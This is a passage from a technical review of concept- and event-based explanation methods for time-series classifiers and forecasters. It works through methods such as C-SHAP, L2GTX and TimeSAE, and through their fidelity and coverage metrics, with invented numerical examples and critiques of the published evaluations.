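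### Attributing predictions to components of the signal

Some properties of a time series extend across the whole series. If the pressure in an engine rises slowly over 100 cycles, no short stretch contains the rise, so a method that assigns importance to short stretches gives each one only a little. *C-SHAP for time series* (Jutte, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses properties of the whole signal as concepts. The method calculates these concepts from the series itself, so nobody has to label examples.

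Their main decomposition is

$$y(t) = y_{\text{Trend}}(t) + y_{\text{Bias}} + y_{\text{Scale}} \times \big(y_{\text{LF}}(t) + y_{\text{Var}}(t) \times y_{\text{HF}}(t)\big).$$

The algorithm first removes the slope of a fitted straight line (the trend), then the average level (the bias), and divides what remains by its largest absolute value (the scale). A wavelet filter then separates slow changes (LF) from fast ones. Finally, the algorithm divides the fast changes by their sliding standard deviation, which measures how their strength varies over time, to get the high-frequency component (HF).

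C-SHAP uses the same Shapley formula as ConceptSHAP with a different $v(S)$. Here $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the components in $S$ come from the series under examination. The other components come from randomly chosen training series, and the method averages the output over 100 such replacements. Six components have only 64 subsets, so C-SHAP can calculate the values exactly. (The formula as Jutte and colleagues print it lacks the factorial on $|S|$, which would give the empty set a weight of zero.)

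In an invented example, a model predicts an engine's remaining life from trend and bias alone. With both components replaced, it predicts 100 cycles on average. With the engine's own trend it predicts 60, with its own bias 90, and with both 40. The trend changes the prediction by −40 if it is added first and by −50 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, −45. The bias changes it by −10 or −20, which gives −15. The two values add up to −60, the change from 100 to 40.

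The post-hoc version recombines the components before passing them to the model, so the decomposition must be invertible, meaning that all the original components together reproduce the original series. A second version trains a new model that receives each component in a separate channel. This version can use components that don't combine into a signal, but it does not explain an existing classifier.

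These explanations are local. To get a global one, Jutte and colleagues average the absolute Shapley values over the test series. Bias and scale mattered most for a model that classifies standing, walking, sitting and lying from an accelerometer above the right knee. This is plausible because the average level reflects the sensor's angle, and walking produces larger movements than the other activities. The trend mattered most for a model that predicts the remaining life of simulated aircraft engines from one pressure sensor. Averaging over components avoids the problem of patterns that shift in time, but absolute values don't show whether a rising trend shortens or lengthens the predicted life. Each bar in the published charts is also an average over ten trained models, whereas an auditor would need the bars for the one model in use.

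The replacements can create inputs unlike those the model was trained on. A series that combines the steep trend of a failing engine with the fluctuations of a new one may resemble no real engine, and the model's output for it may mean little. The list of six concepts is also coarse and has no separate entry for a brief spike. Scale is defined as the largest absolute value, so a single extreme reading can determine it. A high importance for "scale" might therefore reflect either vigorous movement or one sharp spike.

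Different decompositions can explain the same prediction differently. For one recording from the knee sensor, the decomposition above made scale the most influential concept. A standard wavelet decomposition, which splits a signal into a smooth approximation and three levels of detail, made the smooth approximation the most influential and gave little weight to the component with the fast oscillation. Jutte and colleagues think the wavelets spread the amplitude over several components, so no single component represents it. The analyst's choice of decomposition therefore partly determines the explanation, as the choice of concepts does in TCAV.

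### Rules over rises, falls, peaks and troughs

Technicians often describe a curve by what happens in it: it climbs, peaks and drops. Mekonnen, Longo and Dondio (2024), in *A global model-agnostic rule-based XAI method based on Parameterized Event Primitives*, turn such descriptions into rules. A parameterised event is a simple event with a few numbers attached. Their method uses four kinds:

- An increasing or decreasing event has a start time, a duration and an average gradient.
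- A local maximum or minimum has a time and a value.

The method extracts all such events from the series in the test set and clusters each kind separately with k-means. It chooses the number of clusters with the silhouette score, which is high when points lie close to their own cluster and far from the others. It then counts how many events of series $i$ fall into cluster $j$:

$$D_{i,j} = \sum_k \mathbb{1}[E_{i,k} \in C_j].$$

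Each series becomes a row of counts. A decision tree learns to predict the model's label (not the true one) from these rows, and its branches are the explanation. The method needs only the model's inputs and outputs, but the model has no influence on the clusters, so a cluster may mix events that the model treats differently.

The rules are easy to misread. One rule for ECG200 classifies a heartbeat as an infarction if "increases from time 70 to 71" is at most 12.5 and "decreases from time 23 to 29" is at most 3.5. The thresholds apply to counts, and the times are only the centres of clusters. The first condition therefore means that the heartbeat has no more than 12 rises in a cluster whose average member runs from step 70 to step 71. Breaking this condition would take 13 separate rises, which need at least 25 steps, counting the gaps between them. That is more than a quarter of the heartbeat,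 so the condition does not describe a single rise at step 70.

The three printed rules also omit heartbeats with few such rises and four or more of the falls, probably because of a misprint in the second rule. Two of the rules cover heartbeats with more than 12 such rises, which are classed as "normal".

The clusters depend on the units as well. Start times in a long series run up to 500, while gradients are often around 1. Unless someone rescales the parameters, k-means will divide the events mainly by when they happen rather than by how steep they are. The tree is also sometimes trained on few series. Mekonnen and colleagues hold out 25% of ECG200's 200 heartbeats and grow the tree on 70% of those, or 35 heartbeats. The ECG200 trees had 10 nodes on average, but those for FordA, a larger dataset of engine noise, had about 42, which is a lot for a person to keep in mind.

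### Merging local explanations into class summaries

A single tree has to imitate the model everywhere at once. L2GTX uses the same four kinds of events, but explains individual predictions first and then combines the results. It proceeds in five steps:

1. Draw 15 or 30 series per class. For each one, create many altered copies by replacing random segments with zeros, averages or random values. Fit a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from the event counts in these copies, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The coefficients are the importance scores of the event clusters in that series. This local method is called LOMATCE.
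2. Merge similar clusters from different series, keeping the four kinds of events apart.
3. Build a matrix $M$ in which $M_{i,j}$ is the importance of merged cluster $j$ for series $i$, and calculate each cluster's global importance as $I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i |M_{i,j}|}$.
4. Select a fixed number of series, one at a time. Each time, take the series that adds the largest total importance of clusters not yet covered.
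5. For each covered cluster, pool the events of the selected series and report the mean and standard deviation of their time and of their duration or value.

For each class, the output is a short list of events, each with a bar showing its importance. An event might be a local maximum of a certain height within a few steps of a certain point. Mekonnen and colleagues explained two different networks on a dataset of coffee spectra, where position in the series takes the place of time. Both networks gave weight to positions 210 to 240. A heatmap would also have marked this region, but the events describe what happens in it. The important events were mostly high peaks for Robusta beans, and lower peaks and troughs for Arabica.

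Merging clusters can destroy the timing information that makes these summaries useful. The user chooses the percentile of merge distances at which merging stops, and Mekonnen and colleagues use the 95th for their charts. If the local explanations contribute 40 clusters of rises, joining them all into one takes 39 merges. Stopping at the 95th percentile skips about 2 of these, which leaves about 3 clusters. If half the events in one cluster happen at step 50 and half at step 400, the summary will give the time as 225 ± 175, although none of them happens at step 225.

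The selection step seems to neglect evidence against a class. Mekonnen's *Explaining Time Series Classifiers Through Post-Hoc XAI Methods Capturing Temporal Dependencies* states that the aim is to cover clusters with positive importance scores, and L2GTX counts a cluster as covered only if $M_{i,j} > 0$. But the global importance $I_j$ uses absolute values. A peak that strongly lowers the probability of "fault" in every series would therefore have high global importance but never count as covered, so the summary would omit it.

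One can run a new series through the tree and compare the tree's label with the model's. L2GTX does not allow this direct check because its summaries contain no rule for combining events into a prediction. Both methods currently handle only one channel.

### Sparse dictionaries

The methods so far use a handful of components, events or clusters. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large dictionary of concepts and lets only a few of them be active for any one input. Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *TimeSAE*, apply this idea to classifiers and forecasters. In its basic form, the encoder calculates

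$$c = \sigma(Mx + b), \qquad \tilde{x} = g(c),$$

where each row of $M$ is one entry of the dictionary, $c$ contains the strength of each concept, and the decoder $g$ rebuilds the series. (This $g$ has nothing to do with the separation measure in ECLAD-ts.) The function $\sigma$ sets a concept to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a strength of 0.4 becomes 0 and a strength of 0.8 stays 0.8. The actual encoder and decoder stack several convolutional layers around this core.

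The two central parts of the loss are

$$\lVert x - \tilde{x} \rVert^2 + \eta \lVert c \rVert_0 \quad \text{and} \quad \lVert f(x) - f(\tilde{x}) \rVert^2.$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction with few active concepts, where $\lVert c \rVert_0$ counts the active concepts and $\eta$ sets the penalty for each. The second penalises a reconstruction that changes the output of the model $f$, much like the classification term in MAP. Two further terms train the encoder to recognise new combinations of concepts and to keep the effects of changing different concepts separate.

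Like MAP, TimeSAE needs a gradient through $f$ during training, which a forecasting service that returns only forecasts does not provide. Oublal and colleagues' description of TimeSAE as needing no access to the model's structure, parameters or activations is true only of the finished explainer.

The output is partly global and partly local. The dictionary is global because all series share it. The active concepts and the map of important time steps are local, and in their main comparisons Oublal and colleagues score these maps series by series. For a global explanation, one can change the strength of concept $k$, decode the result, run the model again, and average the change in output over the dataset. This average, the causal concept effect, estimates how much the concept matters overall. A concept that raises half of the forecasts and lowers the other half by the same amount would have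 an average effect of zero, so the spread of the changes is also worth checking.

A large dictionary also takes more work to interpret. TimeSAE's dictionary has $r$ times as many entries as a series has values, where $r$ is a setting greater than 1. In the long-jump dataset, each jump is recorded as 34 body coordinates over 50 video frames, or 1,700 values. The dictionary therefore has more than 1,700 entries, which TimeSAE learns from 270 training jumps, and some may describe individual athletes. The entries are also unnamed. TimeSAE links them to terms such as "good take-off" by fitting concept activation regions, which requires labelled examples.

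Other sparse autoencoders work on the model's internal representations. *TSAE* (2026) encodes and reconstructs the hidden representations of a forecasting model, and encourages neighbouring time segments to activate the same concepts if their raw signals are similar. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) presents a dictionary of concepts for an already trained clinical model, and learns how long each concept extends in time. Such dictionaries are closer to what the model encodes than TimeSAE's is. But Oublal and colleagues point out that a model may encode a feature without using it in its predictions, so checking whether the model uses a concept still requires changing the concept and observing the output.

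The table compares the eight main methods by what they require and produce. Those that require only a model's inputs and outputs also work for models that are not neural networks.

| Method | Access to the model | Form of output | Human input |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECLAD-ts | Activations of several layers, gradients | Masks over time steps, with a signed score per channel | Choose layers and number of concepts; recognise the patterns |
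| ConceptSHAP | Activations of one layer, and the layers after it | Concept vectors shown as masks, each with a Shapley value | Choose layer and number of concepts; recognise the patterns |
| MultiVISION | Activations of one layer and its receptive field | Clusters of input windows, with their frequency per class | Choose layer, threshold and number of clusters; recognise the patterns |
| TCAV | Activations and gradients at one layer | One score per named concept and class | Name the concepts; label or construct examples and counterexamples |
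| C-SHAP (post-hoc version) | Inputs and outputs | Average contribution of each component, such as trend or scale | Choose the decomposition and its settings |
| Parameterised-event tree | Inputs and outputs | Decision tree over counts of rises, falls, peaks and troughs | Choose the kinds of events; prune the tree |
| L2GTX | Inputs and outputs | List of typical events per class, with time, size and importance | Set the number of series and the degree of merging |
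| TimeSAE | Inputs and outputs, plus a gradient (exact or approximate) in training | Importance map per series; average effect of each concept over the dataset | Tune sparsity and dictionary size; label examples to name concepts |

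## How fidelity to the model is measured

Researchers can estimate fidelity indirectly by comparing the explanation's predictions with the model's, altering a signal and recording how the output changes, or training a model on artificial data that contains known patterns. All three methods can give a high score to an explanation that misdescribes the model.

### Agreement between a series and its prototype

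ProtoScore measures fidelity under the name "Correctness". Monke and colleagues match each series with a prototype, decode the prototype into a curve, and give that curve to the classifier like any other input. The score is the share of series for which the two predictions are the same:

$$CR = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\,y_i = y_{p_i}\,],$$

where $y_i$ is the model's label for series $i$ and $y_{p_i}$ is its label for the matching prototype.

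The formula does not correct for chance. In the invented example of 100 signals, explanation A agreed with the model on 90 signals and B on 95, but always answering "normal" would agree on 60. Subtracting this baseline from the agreement and dividing by the largest possible improvement over it gives (0.90 − 0.60)/0.40 = 0.75 for A and (0.95 − 0.60)/0.40 ≈ 0.88 for B. If the model had labelled 95 of the 100 signals "normal", a raw agreement of 0.95 would have been no better than always answering "normal". Raw scores from datasets with different class proportions are therefore not comparable.

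The true labels also influence the result, because ProtoScore separates the series by true class before clustering them. An accurate model will therefore give most members of a cluster the same label, and a prototype gets nearly the full score for its cluster if the model gives it that label too. Almost any recorded fault signal could score this well for a cluster of faults, whether or not it shows what those faults have in common.

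Monke and colleagues argue that for built-in prototypes this score depends only on how well the decoder reconstructs the data, because the prototype otherwise reflects the model's behaviour exactly. This is true if the model always picks the class of the nearest prototype. But in the usual MSP design, the final layer weighs the distances to all prototypes, so the model can label a series differently from its nearest prototype even with a perfect decoder.

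### Fidelity of a surrogate model

A surrogate is a simpler model that imitates the one under study. The parameterised-event tree imitates the whole classifier, so its fidelity is simply how often the two agree. L2GTX has a separate linear surrogate for each sampled series and none for the whole classifier. Mekonnen and colleagues therefore define its "global faithfulness" as an average of local scores:

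$$GF(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x_i \in S} R^2(x_i),$$

where $S$ is the set of selected series. $R^2$ is 1 minus the surrogate's squared error divided by the squared deviation of the model's outputs from their mean. Suppose the model gives four altered copies of a signal fault probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, and the surrogate predicts 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. With equal weights, the squared errors add up to 0.10 and the squared deviations to 0.40, so $R^2$ is 0.75. This surrogate ranks the copies correctly but reproduces only half the size of the changes.

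Mekonnen and colleagues tested L2GTX on six datasets with one channel each: heartbeats (ECG200), hand movements (GunPoint), coffee spectra (Coffee), engine noise (FordA and the noisier FordB), and artificial curves in three shapes (CBF). They explained a fully convolutional network (FCN) and a variant with an added recurrent branch for long-range dependencies (LSTM-FCN). For each combination of dataset and model, they used three random seeds and four merge percentiles, which control how strongly L2GTX merges similar event clusters. The table shows the mean global faithfulness and its 95% confidence interval for the weakest and strongest merging.

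| Dataset | FCN, 25th percentile | FCN, 95th percentile | LSTM-FCN, 25th percentile | LSTM-FCN, 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG200 | 0.784 ± 0.015 | 0.792 ± 0.014 | 0.828 ± 0.010 | 0.831 ± 0.007 |
| GunPoint | 0.593 ± 0.007 | 0.597 ± 0.011 | 0.617 ± 0.074 | 0.638 ± 0.011 |
| Coffee | 0.683 ± 0.010 | 0.678 ± 0.015 | 0.617 ± 0.008 | 0.608 ± 0.003 |
| FordA | 0.674 ± 0.021 | 0.672 ± 0.028 | 0.618 ± 0.028 | 0.627 ± 0.035 |
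| FordB | 0.675 ± 0.008 | 0.673 ± 0.029 | 0.661 ± 0.021 | 0.655 ± 0.027 |
| CBF | 0.625 ± 0.018 | 0.625 ± 0.008 | 0.519 ± 0.020 | 0.502 ± 0.015 |

The 50th and 75th percentiles gave similar values, and the means for any one dataset and classifier differed by at most 0.05. Mekonnen and colleagues conclude that L2GTX can compress its explanations without losing faithfulness.

This conclusion doesn't follow from the numbers, because L2GTX fits the local surrogates before it merges anything. The $R^2$ of a series is the same whether the final summary contains 3 clusters or 30. Merging can affect the score only by changing which series L2GTX selects, and with two classes it selects half of the sampled series at every setting. The score would therefore stay about the same even if merging combined events at step 50 and step 400 into one event at "225 ± 175". Global faithfulness measures the local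 explanations that go into the summary rather than the summary itself, which is all the reader sees.

The values are still informative as a measure of the local explanations. On CBF, the linear surrogates reproduced only about half of the variation in the LSTM-FCN's output, although that classifier had a mean test accuracy of 1.00. On ECG200, the FCN had its lowest test accuracy and the LSTM-FCN tied its lowest, but faithfulness was highest for both. An accurate classifier can evidently be hard to describe by counting rises, falls, peaks and troughs.

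Surrogates can imitate forecasting models too. *TsSHAP* (Raykar, Jati and colleagues, 2023) cuts the history of a series at successive points and collects the model's forecasts from each cut. It then trains an ensemble of decision trees to predict these forecasts, rather than the values that later occurred, from features such as the previous day's sales, a rolling maximum, or whether the date is a holiday. SHAP scores for the trees provide the explanation.

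For classical forecasters such as exponential smoothing, Raykar and colleagues refit the model at every cut, so the surrogate imitates a sequence of slightly different models. For forecasts several steps ahead, the surrogate uses its own earlier predictions as inputs, so its errors can accumulate. Even a surrogate that imitates the forecaster perfectly may use different features. If this Monday's sales are nearly always the same as last Monday's, the surrogate may rely on one and the forecaster on the other, and their predictions will still agree.

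### Accuracy from the concepts alone

ConceptSHAP's measure of fidelity is its completeness score. Yeh, Kim and colleagues introduced it in the preprint *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019). They define it as

$$\eta = \frac{a_c - a_r}{a_f - a_r}.$$

Here $a_f$ is the accuracy of the full model, $a_r$ is the accuracy of random guessing, and $a_c$ is the accuracy from the concepts alone, after a small network $g$ has rebuilt the layer's activations from the concept scores. If the accuracy is 0.86 from the concepts, 0.95 from the full model and 0.50 from guessing, completeness is (0.86 − 0.50)/(0.95 − 0.50) = 0.80.

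The completeness score applies to a set of concepts, which matters when the concepts work only in combination. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a model computing the exclusive "or" of several independent features. Suppose a model reports a fault when exactly one of two valves is open, and each valve is independently open half the time. The state of one valve alone does not help predict the output, so the concept for either valve has a completeness of 0, while the two concepts together have a completeness of 1. TCAV can miss such concepts because it measures only the effect of a small step in one direction.

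However, Yeh and colleagues calculate all the accuracies against the true labels, not the model's predictions. In the example with 0.86 and 0.95, the version that uses only the concepts might share some of the model's mistakes or none. With two classes, it could agree with the model on anywhere from 81% to 91% of the series.

This can even reverse the ranking of two explanations. Suppose that in the invented example the 10 drifting signals came from healthy machines with a sensor that was warming up, and that every spike was a real fault. The model would be right on 90 signals. Explanation A, which mentions only spikes, would be right on all 100, and B would be right on 85. With a guessing accuracy of 0.50, the completeness formula gives A 0.50/0.40 = 1.25 and B 0.35/0.40 ≈ 0.88. A scores higher because it omits the model's mistake, even though B describes the model better.

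Using the model's predictions as the target avoids this. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) derives such an expression for the main term of the score, for a single concept $c(x)$ that is either present (+1) or absent (−1) and a model whose prediction $h(x)$ is also +1 or −1:

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{\ell \in \{-1, +1\}} \big|\mathbb{E}[h(x) \mid c(x) = \ell]\big| \cdot \Pr(c(x) = \ell).$$

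The model labels all 30 signals containing the concept "spike" as "fault", so they contribute 1 × 0.30. Of the other 70, it labels 10 "fault" and 60 "normal", so they contribute (50/70) × 0.70 = 0.50. The result is $S$ = 0.90, which equals A's agreement with the model. In this simple case, completeness equals output agreement when each group gets its most common label.

Completeness also depends on how powerful $g$ is. Yeh and colleagues use a two-layer network with 500 hidden units. It receives the concept scores for every position in the input, so it can use the timing and combinations of concepts, which a list with one importance value per concept does not show. Yeh and colleagues suggest that if completeness is high but the concepts make no sense to people, the model may be relying on other concepts that are hard to explain. Alternatively, $g$ may be using information in the scores that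 no single concept expresses.

Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, use a definition of completeness for image classifiers that needs neither labels nor $g$. They divide the weights of the final linear layer into a part for each concept and a remainder, which add up exactly to the original weights. A small remainder means that the concepts account for most of the layer. But this definition depends only on the weights, so a concept that almost never occurs in the data could still contribute a lot to completeness.

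### Removing a concept from the signal

A concept that contributes a lot to accuracy may not change the output much. Yeh and colleagues showed this with a film-review classifier by adding phrases typical of a concept to the end of every test review. One negative concept had a ConceptSHAP value of 0.280, and its phrases lowered the average output from 0.516 to 0.103. Another had a higher value, 0.306, but its phrases lowered the average output only to 0.364. Yeh and colleagues suspect that the second concept helps more with mildly negative reviews, which the first cannot explain well.

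For time series, an evaluator can remove a concept by replacing the stretch of signal that contains it. If $x_i^{-c}$ is series $i$ without concept $c$, the average effect on the output for class $k$ is

$$D_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[f_k(x_i) - f_k(x_i^{-c})\big].$$

If the probability of "fault" drops from 0.9 to 0.2 in one signal and from 0.8 to 0.7 in another, the average effect is 0.4.

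The difficulty is that something has to fill the gap. Suppose the pressure in a pump is normally 2 and briefly jumps to 5, and the model reacts to any sudden jump:

- **Zeros** replace the spike with a sharp dip from 2 to 0. The model still detects a jump and answers "fault", so the spike appears not to matter.
- **The mean of the series** is slightly above 2 because of the spike, which leaves a small step at either end of the gap.
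- **Noise** could resemble vibration, and the model may have learned to treat vibration as a fault of its own.
- **Linear interpolation** connects the two ends of the gap with a straight line and removes the spike cleanly. If the concept is a slow drift, however, the straight line puts the drift back.

An evaluator who fills every gap with zeros could therefore conclude that the spike has no effect, and one who interpolates could conclude the same about the drift. Grobrügge and colleagues describe similar problems with images. Many colours used to cover part of an image are not neutral to the classifier, and methods that reconstruct the hidden part may reveal what was there.

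Evidence on the size of this problem for time series comes from importance scores for single time steps. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, used the degradation score:

$$DS = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(PC_{\mathrm{LeRF},i} - PC_{\mathrm{MoRF},i}\big).$$

$PC_{\mathrm{MoRF},i}$ is the probability of the predicted class at stage $i$ of the replacement when the most relevant steps are replaced first, and $PC_{\mathrm{LeRF},i}$ is the same probability when the least relevant steps are replaced first. If the probability falls to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 with the most relevant steps first and to 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 with the least relevant first, the score is the mean difference, 0.5. Comparing the two orders is useful because some fillers disturb the model wherever they are inserted.

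Baer and colleagues tested five attribution methods on four datasets with two network architectures. They replaced up to half of each series with one of six fillers or with constants between −2 and 2. Zeros and a local average often gave the highest scores. On the FordB and Wafer datasets, random noise did relatively well for InceptionTime with several attribution methods, but zeros or the local average were better for ResNet. Because the best filler for a dataset depended on the model, a fixed filler could favour one model's explanations over another's.

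The effect of a filler also depended on the class. In an example from Baer and colleagues, an evaluation works perfectly for one class ($DS$ = 1) and not at all for the other ($DS$ = 0), yet the average of 0.5 looks moderately good. They therefore subtract half the difference between the classes, which reduces the score to 0. In their experiments, the fillers that worked best overall often had the largest differences between classes. They attribute this to classifiers that associate certain filler values with one class. If a classifier associates flat stretches with the "normal" class, flattening part of a normal signal will not change its label, however important that part was.

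Studies also define "noise" differently. Baer and colleagues matched it to the mean and spread of each series, while *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025), which used synthetic data, drew it from the same standard normal distribution for every series. Using zeros is equivalent to using the mean when the data are normalised to a mean of zero, as in Baer and colleagues' datasets, but not for raw sensor readings.

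For text and images, *Beyond Attribution* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) replaces fixed fillers with a generative model that rewrites the input with or without a given concept. A separate model then checks the result, and on average 96.8% of the edited inputs met the requirement. A similar check for time series would detect drift that interpolation had left in place, but not whether the generative model had also smoothed the rest of the signal. Until reliable editors exist for sensor data, it seems sensible to repeat each removal with several fillers and report the range of effects.

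### Planted patterns

Artificial data make it possible to compare an explanation with patterns whose positions are known. Holzapfel and colleagues evaluated ECLAD-ts in this way on three datasets:

- **syntheticL2** has one channel with a square wave and noise in the background. Series in class 0 contain a planted pattern and those in class 1 do not. Holzapfel and colleagues count the uninterrupted background as a second relevant pattern.
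- **syntheticL4** has one channel with a sine wave and noise in the background. An upward bump marks class 0 and a downward bump marks class 1.
- **syntheticLm** has two channels and three classes. One pattern in the first channel marks one class, another pattern in the second channel marks another class, and series in the remaining class contain neither. The backgrounds are a sine wave and a random polynomial.

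The comparison of ECLAD-ts with the original ECLAD, ConceptSHAP and MultiVISION used three architectures (InceptionTime, ResNet18 and DenseNet121), each trained with ten random seeds. Every model classified the validation data perfectly.

Two scores summarise the results. Both first match each concept with the closest planted pattern, provided that the distance between their masks is at most 20% of the maximum. Representation correctness is the negative of the average distance between the matched concepts and their patterns, so 0 is perfect. Importance correctness is the average importance of the matched concepts minus that of the unmatched ones, divided by the highest importance of any concept. For example, if two matched concepts have importances of 1.0 and 0.6 and two unmatched ones have importances of 0.2 and 0, importance correctness is (0.8 − 0.1) / 1.0 = 0.7.

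Representation correctness is averaged over matches, so it cannot be calculated for a method that has none. Holzapfel and colleagues assign such a method −0.2, which is 40% of the maximum penalty. They chose this value for the plots, and it indicates only that the method found no match, not how far away its concepts were. Because unmatched concepts do not affect representation correctness, a method could produce one accurate mask and nineteen meaningless ones and still get an excellent score.

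The two ECLAD methods localised the patterns in syntheticL2 best, with nearly equal scores because they find their concepts in the same way. MultiVISION localised only the background. ConceptSHAP scored well with InceptionTime but inconsistently with the other architectures. Its good scores were partly accidental, because its masks often covered whole series of one class, and such masks perfectly match "uninterrupted background".

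On syntheticL4, ConceptSHAP and MultiVISION had a representation correctness of −0.2 in every run. On syntheticLm, ECLAD-ts was the only method with any matches. ECLAD found the same stretches of time, but its masks covered both channels and so did not match a pattern that was in only one. ECLAD-ts makes a separate copy of each mask for every channel, so if the timing is right, one of the copies will fit. This output format explains part of its advantage here, and its importance scores have to show which channel matters. ECLAD-ts had the highest average importance correctness on all three datasets.

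Holzapfel and colleagues attribute ConceptSHAP's incoherent scores to redundancy, which would lower the method's importance correctness even if the Shapley values were exact. In syntheticL2, one good concept is enough to classify every series. Suppose five concepts all capture the relevant difference and share the credit equally. If only one of them matched a planted pattern, it would have the same importance as the other four, and importance correctness would be 0. The low score would come partly from the metric's assumption that concepts without a match should be unimportant.

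#### Why a planted pattern is only a proxy

A model can classify perfectly without using every planted pattern. The ECLAD-ts scores suggested that this happened on both datasets with one channel. On syntheticL2, the background was the most important concept, and the planted pattern mattered less. The model seemed to detect whether anything interrupted the square wave, which Holzapfel and colleagues call shortcut learning. The scores indicated that an InceptionTime model trained on syntheticL4 relied mainly on the downward bump and recognised the other class by the bump's absence.

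Importance correctness penalises an explanation for accurately reporting that a model uses only some of the planted patterns. Suppose a model trained on syntheticL4 uses only the downward bump. A perfect explanation would give that bump an importance of 1 and everything else an importance of 0. But both bumps count as relevant, so importance correctness, the average importance of the matched concepts, would be 0.5 instead of 1. An explanation that wrongly gave both bumps an importance of 1 would score 1. Holzapfel and colleagues acknowledge that models can learn just some of the planted patterns, so they call the patterns a proxy for the truth about the model.

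Monke and colleagues rejected planted prototypes as a test for a similar reason. Such a test compares the explanation with the dataset, so a correct explanation of a model that has learned the data badly will get a low score. Perfect accuracy reduces this problem but does not remove it, since a model can classify perfectly without using one of the bumps. A simple additional test would be to run the model on a sine wave without any bump. If it predicted class 0, it would probably be using the absence of the downward bump as evidence for that class. One could then score the explanations against what the model was shown to use.

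#### Real recordings and the fairness of the comparison

On real recordings, Holzapfel and colleagues compared the concepts with features that experts already considered important. The GunPoint dataset contains hand movements of actors who draw and point either a prop gun or an empty hand. Actors with the gun make an extra lifting movement before the hand reaches the higher position, while actors without it overshoot when they lower the hand. For an InceptionTime model with 96.6% validation accuracy, both ECLAD methods found concepts that matched these movements, while ConceptSHAP and MultiVISION produced very broad masks.

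The results for the sheet-metal press were similar. According to experts, the most important parts of the force curve are the beginning and end of the slopes before the dip in the middle. The model had 99.7% validation accuracy. ECLAD-ts gave the slopes of class 1 very high importance, while the other two methods again mainly marked the background.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the artificial data. For each dataset, Holzapfel and colleagues show plots for a single trained model, without fidelity scores. A match with expert knowledge is reassuring, but a model can reach 96.6% accuracy using features that experts never mention. A faithful explanation of such a model would look worse in this comparison because it would match expert knowledge less closely.

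The design of the experiments may also have favoured ECLAD-ts. Holzapfel and colleagues adapted the three competing methods to their setting themselves. They used four layers of each network for the ECLAD methods but only one for ConceptSHAP and MultiVISION, and they turned MultiVISION's measure of how representative a concept is into an importance score. Both metrics came from an earlier paper on the original ECLAD, which two of them co-wrote. They say that ConceptSHAP and MultiVISION might work properly on time series with further changes, for instance if the plots showed only a meaningful part of the receptive field. The large differences in representation correctness probably reflect a real problem with wide receptive fields, but a comparison by an independent group would be more convincing.

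### Can a check of the outputs replace access to the internals?

Holzapfel and colleagues did not test prototype methods, but their warning about missed shortcuts is partly about the kind of autoencoder that MAP uses. Such an autoencoder extracts features from the data that may not be the ones the classifier has learned. However, the classifier influences MAP's prototypes through the classification term in the loss, and ProtoScore checks the decoded prototypes by running them through the model.

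Suppose every fault recording contains a calibration pulse at step 20 and a spike at step 50, and the model's prediction depends only on the pulse. A typical fault prototype will show both. The model labels it "fault", so output agreement is perfect. MAP's classification term penalises a prototype without the pulse, but its reconstruction term also preserves the spike. An engineer who sees both will probably attribute the prediction to the spike, because faults usually look like spikes.

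The output check therefore penalizes prototypes that omit something the model depends on, but it does not identify features the model does not use. The objection by Holzapfel and colleagues is right to that extent.

But the engineer can find the shortcut without access to the model's internals. The model's output changes to "normal" if she removes the pulse from the prototype, but stays "fault" if she removes only the spike. She has to think of testing the pulse, and the values she fills in can mislead her, but a prototype that shows the pulse at least lets her notice it.

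Access to the model's internals is most useful for finding candidate patterns, especially ones that nobody expected. ECLAD-ts, for example, would probably put the pulse and the spike into separate clusters, which makes both easier to find. But the model may encode the spike without using it, so ECLAD-ts still has to calculate how small changes in the signal affect the output.

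## How coverage of the model's decisions is measured

An explanation can be accurate and still omit part of the model's behaviour. Coverage measures how complete the explanation is, but researchers use the word for at least three quantities: the share of inputs to which a concept applies, the share of the model's decisions that the explanation accounts for, and the share of groups in the data that have a prototype. The same explanation can score 1 on one of these and 0 on another.

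### Inputs and decisions

Coverage of inputs is the share of the $N$ series to which at least one concept applies:

$$C_{\text{inputs}} = \frac{|\{i : \text{some concept applies to } x_i\}|}{N}.$$

In the invented example of 100 signals, explanation A has only the concept "spike", which applies to 30 signals, so its coverage of inputs is 0.30. Explanation B also has the concept "drift", which adds 15 signals, including the 5 it matches by mistake, so its coverage is 0.45. A concept that matched every signal would give a coverage of 1. ECLAD-ts assigns every time step to some concept, so its coverage of inputs is always 1, even when the concepts are poor.

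One remedy is to penalise false matches. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, describes a way of choosing prototypes that cover as many points as possible in their own cluster and as few as possible from other clusters.

Coverage of decisions starts from what the model did. For class $k$, it is the share of the model's decisions for that class that the explanation reproduces:

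$$C_k = \frac{|\{i : f(x_i) = k \text{ and } e(x_i) = k\}|}{|\{i : f(x_i) = k\}|},$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the model's label and $e(x_i)$ is the label that follows from the explanation.

| | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| Signals to which a concept applies | 30 of 100 | 45 of 100 |
| "Fault" decisions accounted for | 30 of 40 (75%) | 40 of 40 (100%) |
| "Fault" decisions caused by drift | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
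| "Normal" decisions accounted for | 60 of 60 (100%) | 55 of 60 (92%) |
| Agreement with the model | 90% | 95% |

Output agreement is the average of the class values, weighted by how often the model chooses each class. For A this gives 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.90. The score is high even though A misses the drifts, because the 30 spikes raise the value for the fault class and the 60 normal signals raise the overall average.

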